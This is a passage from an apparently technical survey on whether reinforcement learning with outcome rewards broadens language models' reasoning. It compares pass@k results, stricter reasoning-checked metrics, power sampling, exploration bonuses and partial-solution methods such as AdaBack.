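Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.05. After training, it always solves 60% of the problems but solves each of the rest with probability 0.001. Training raises pass@1 from 5% to 60% and lowers pass@64 from 96% to 62%. At $k = 10{,}000$, both models would solve nearly every problem. A lower pass@k after training therefore shows that some success probabilities have fallen well below $1/k$, but not that any are zero.

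Guessing inflates pass@k. Random guesses at AIME answers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, would give a pass@1,024 of 64%.

### Problems gained and lost in training

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained on outcome rewards. The trained models had higher pass@$k$ at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at $k = 128$. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

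Guessing does not seem to explain the whole pattern. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems it solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They found one for five of six hard AIME problems, leaving out an ambiguous case.

They also argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, because the base model gives them a low perplexity, meaning a high average probability per token. This evidence comes from only two AIME problems. A particular response with low perplexity can also be very unlikely to be sampled, since a 1,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about $10^{-79}$. The comparison shows that the trained model's responses resemble typical ones from the base model, but it doesn't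 measure how often the base model would reach a correct answer.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the starting model on each question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
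| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

There were few gains partly because the starting model had failed few questions. ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 5.7% of the questions that its starting model had failed and lost 6.8% of those it had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the same model can solve a question with a success probability near $1/k$ in one evaluation and fail it in another. But chance alone would produce about the same number of gains as losses.

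On one of their tasks, a set of dice puzzles, 64 attempts were too few to show what the starting model could solve. This model, from which an earlier version of ProRL was trained, solved none of the puzzles in one attempt and 20% in 64 attempts, but all of them in 8,192. The trained model solved 18% in one attempt and all of them in 32. The success of training here fits the theory, because the starting model's chance of solving each puzzle in one attempt was probably no lower than about one in several thousand.

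The query bounds can explain why a model learns to solve few new problems in training, but not why it stops solving some that it could solve before. With a yes-or-no reward, the best policy under a KL penalty never makes a correct response less likely than it was before training. Wu and colleagues prove that this policy therefore can't lower expected pass@k for any $k$. The losses must come from differences between real training and this ideal, such as learning from a limited number of samples and sharing weights across all prompts. Huang and colleagues' proof that collapse can occur even with exact gradients shows that a poor optimisation path can also cause losses.

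Training on correct solutions gave wider coverage. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised learning or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO gave a higher pass@1 (40.8% against 36.0%), but pass@256 rose from 63.2% to 66.9% with supervised learning and fell to 55.2% with DAPO. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@$k$ than its base model at every $k$ they tested.

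### Counting only sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives base models too much credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. The paper's measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning before it (the chain of thought) are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using a smaller language model to judge each chain several times.

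The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on Math-500 and another competition set, where the base model already solved most problems within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

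These results depend on the judge, which Wen and colleagues checked by hand on some of the hardest problems. Even a fairly reliable judge can distort a score based on many attempts. If a base model reached the right answer by flawed reasoning 5% of the time, and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of those chains, 1,024 attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. That error would favour the base model, but the judge could also favour the trained model by wrongly rejecting the base model's sound but untidy solutions. Combining several verdicts reduces both kinds of error only if the judge does not make the same mistake each time.

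Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to reinforce correct reasoning, even though it rewards only answers. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the probability after flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of responses with correct reasoning. In a large group of responses, the average advantage of a correct chain is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

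where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive when $\alpha > \beta$. But the theorem requires $\sigma > 0$, so it excludes groups in which every response fails, and those are the cases behind the exponential bound.

They sampled 64 responses from the base model for each of about 17,000 training questions and labelled a question hard if all 64 failed. During DAPO training, the average success rate on the hard questions rose. Some of these questions may have had a small but nonzero chance of success. At 1% per attempt, a group of 16 responses contains at least one correct response about 15% of the time. The model may also have learned from easier questions, which is impossible in the theory's hard problem. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

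### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training mainly raises the probability of responses that the base model already favours, a better sampling method might have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from the power distribution, which is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

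This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a base model chooses token $a$ with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or token $b$ with probability 0.4, followed by the only possible ending. If we raise only the first token's probabilities to the fourth power and renormalize, the model chooses $a$ 84% of the time. If we do the same to the probabilities of whole responses, it chooses $b$ 99.5% of the time, because each response that starts with $a$ has a probability of only 0.06.

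Exact sampling is intractable, so Karan and Du used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that repeatedly proposes changes to parts of a response. The method required no training or reward queries, and it matched and sometimes exceeded the single-attempt accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

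In an October 2026 check, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found a much less consistent benefit. With eight attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base succeeded 33 times (13.75%) using power sampling and 23 times (9.58%) using standard sampling. On 90 problems from the three previous years, both methods scored 10%. Across all 120 problems, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

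Where power sampling works, the base model already gave good responses higher probability, so part of the gain from outcome training requires no new information from rewards. But power sampling can't overcome the base-model barrier. If a correct response is less likely than the wrong ones, raising every probability to the fourth power makes it even less likely.

### Exploration that saves reward queries

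Foster and colleagues' theory suggests that a learner can use fewer reward queries by drawing many responses and scoring only the novel ones. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* tests this with a fixed model. The method draws a large pool of responses and averages the model's hidden states over each response to get its feature vector. It picks the first response at random, then repeatedly adds the one whose features differ most from those already chosen. The checker scores only the chosen responses.

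For Qwen-2.5-14b-Instruct, this method improved efficiency in checker calls by more than 50% over random sampling on four tasks, including competition mathematics and programming. It did not save computation, because the model still had to generate the whole pool of responses. Checker calls can therefore fall without a fall in computation, as in the theory, but this saving is far smaller than the exponential gaps in the worst-case bounds. The method relaxes the assumption that a failed response rules out only itself, since a failure also makes responses with similar features less worth checking.

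During training, a simpler version adds a novelty bonus to the reward for every sampled response. When all responses in a group fail, their bonuses can still differ, so the model's weights can change even without a success. On AIME 2024, the resulting model achieved the same success rate with 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model with 256. It also avoided the usual fall below the base model's success rate with many attempts. This comparison counts attempts after training, so it does not show that training used fewer reward queries.

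### Starting near zero

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaBack, a method for training a model when every training problem has a written solution. AdaBack shows the model the first part of the solution, lets it write the rest, and rewards only the final result. If the average reward is below a threshold, AdaBack reveals more of that solution next time; otherwise it reveals less.

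One test of AdaBack used a task where random answers almost never succeed. The input is 16 bits, $x_1, \ldots, x_{16}$. For each one, the model writes a bit $y_i$ of its choice and then the bit $z_i = z_{i-1} \oplus y_i \oplus x_i$, where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 and $z_0 = 0$. A random answer is correct once in 65,536 attempts on average. After supervised training on 1,024 examples, a model with about a billion parameters learned only the format, and ordinary outcome training did not improve it. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. When the model has to write only the last pair of bits, it guesses correctly about half the time. Once it has learned that pair, learning each earlier pair takes a similarly short search.

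Each $z_i$ is the parity of three earlier bits, and 25 examples are almost always enough for a learner with unlimited computation to identify which three. Supervised training therefore failed for computational reasons, and partial solutions made the rule easier for gradient descent to find.

On real problems, most of the improvement came simply from having solutions. Amani and colleagues joined pairs of grade-school problems into longer ones and trained Llama 3 models of two sizes.

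| Training | Accuracy, 1B model | Accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised training, then outcome rewards | 6.9% | 42.7% |
| AdaBack | 8.5% | 49.2% |
| Supervised training, then AdaBack | 11.3% | 42.2% |

AdaBack gave no benefit where ordinary outcome training already solved nearly all the training problems. Its successes came with two assumptions of the lower bound relaxed: the learner had correct responses to its training prompts, and it could start from a correct prefix instead of the bare prompt.

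A teacher can also supply solutions to only a few of the training problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled 256 responses to each training problem, three times, to find the limit of what the model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solved and ten that it usually failed to solve within 256 attempts. Next, they applied ordinary GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They ran three such rounds.

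Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain outcome training lowered it by 0.5. The method relaxes the assumption that every success comes from the learner's own attempts. The gains on new problems suggest that a model can learn transferable methods from a few dozen solutions, unlike in the hard problem of Theorem 10. But the comparison changes both the teaching and the choice of training problems, so it does not show how much each contributed. Finding the 20 problems also takes a lot of computation, with up to 768 scored responses per training problem in every round.
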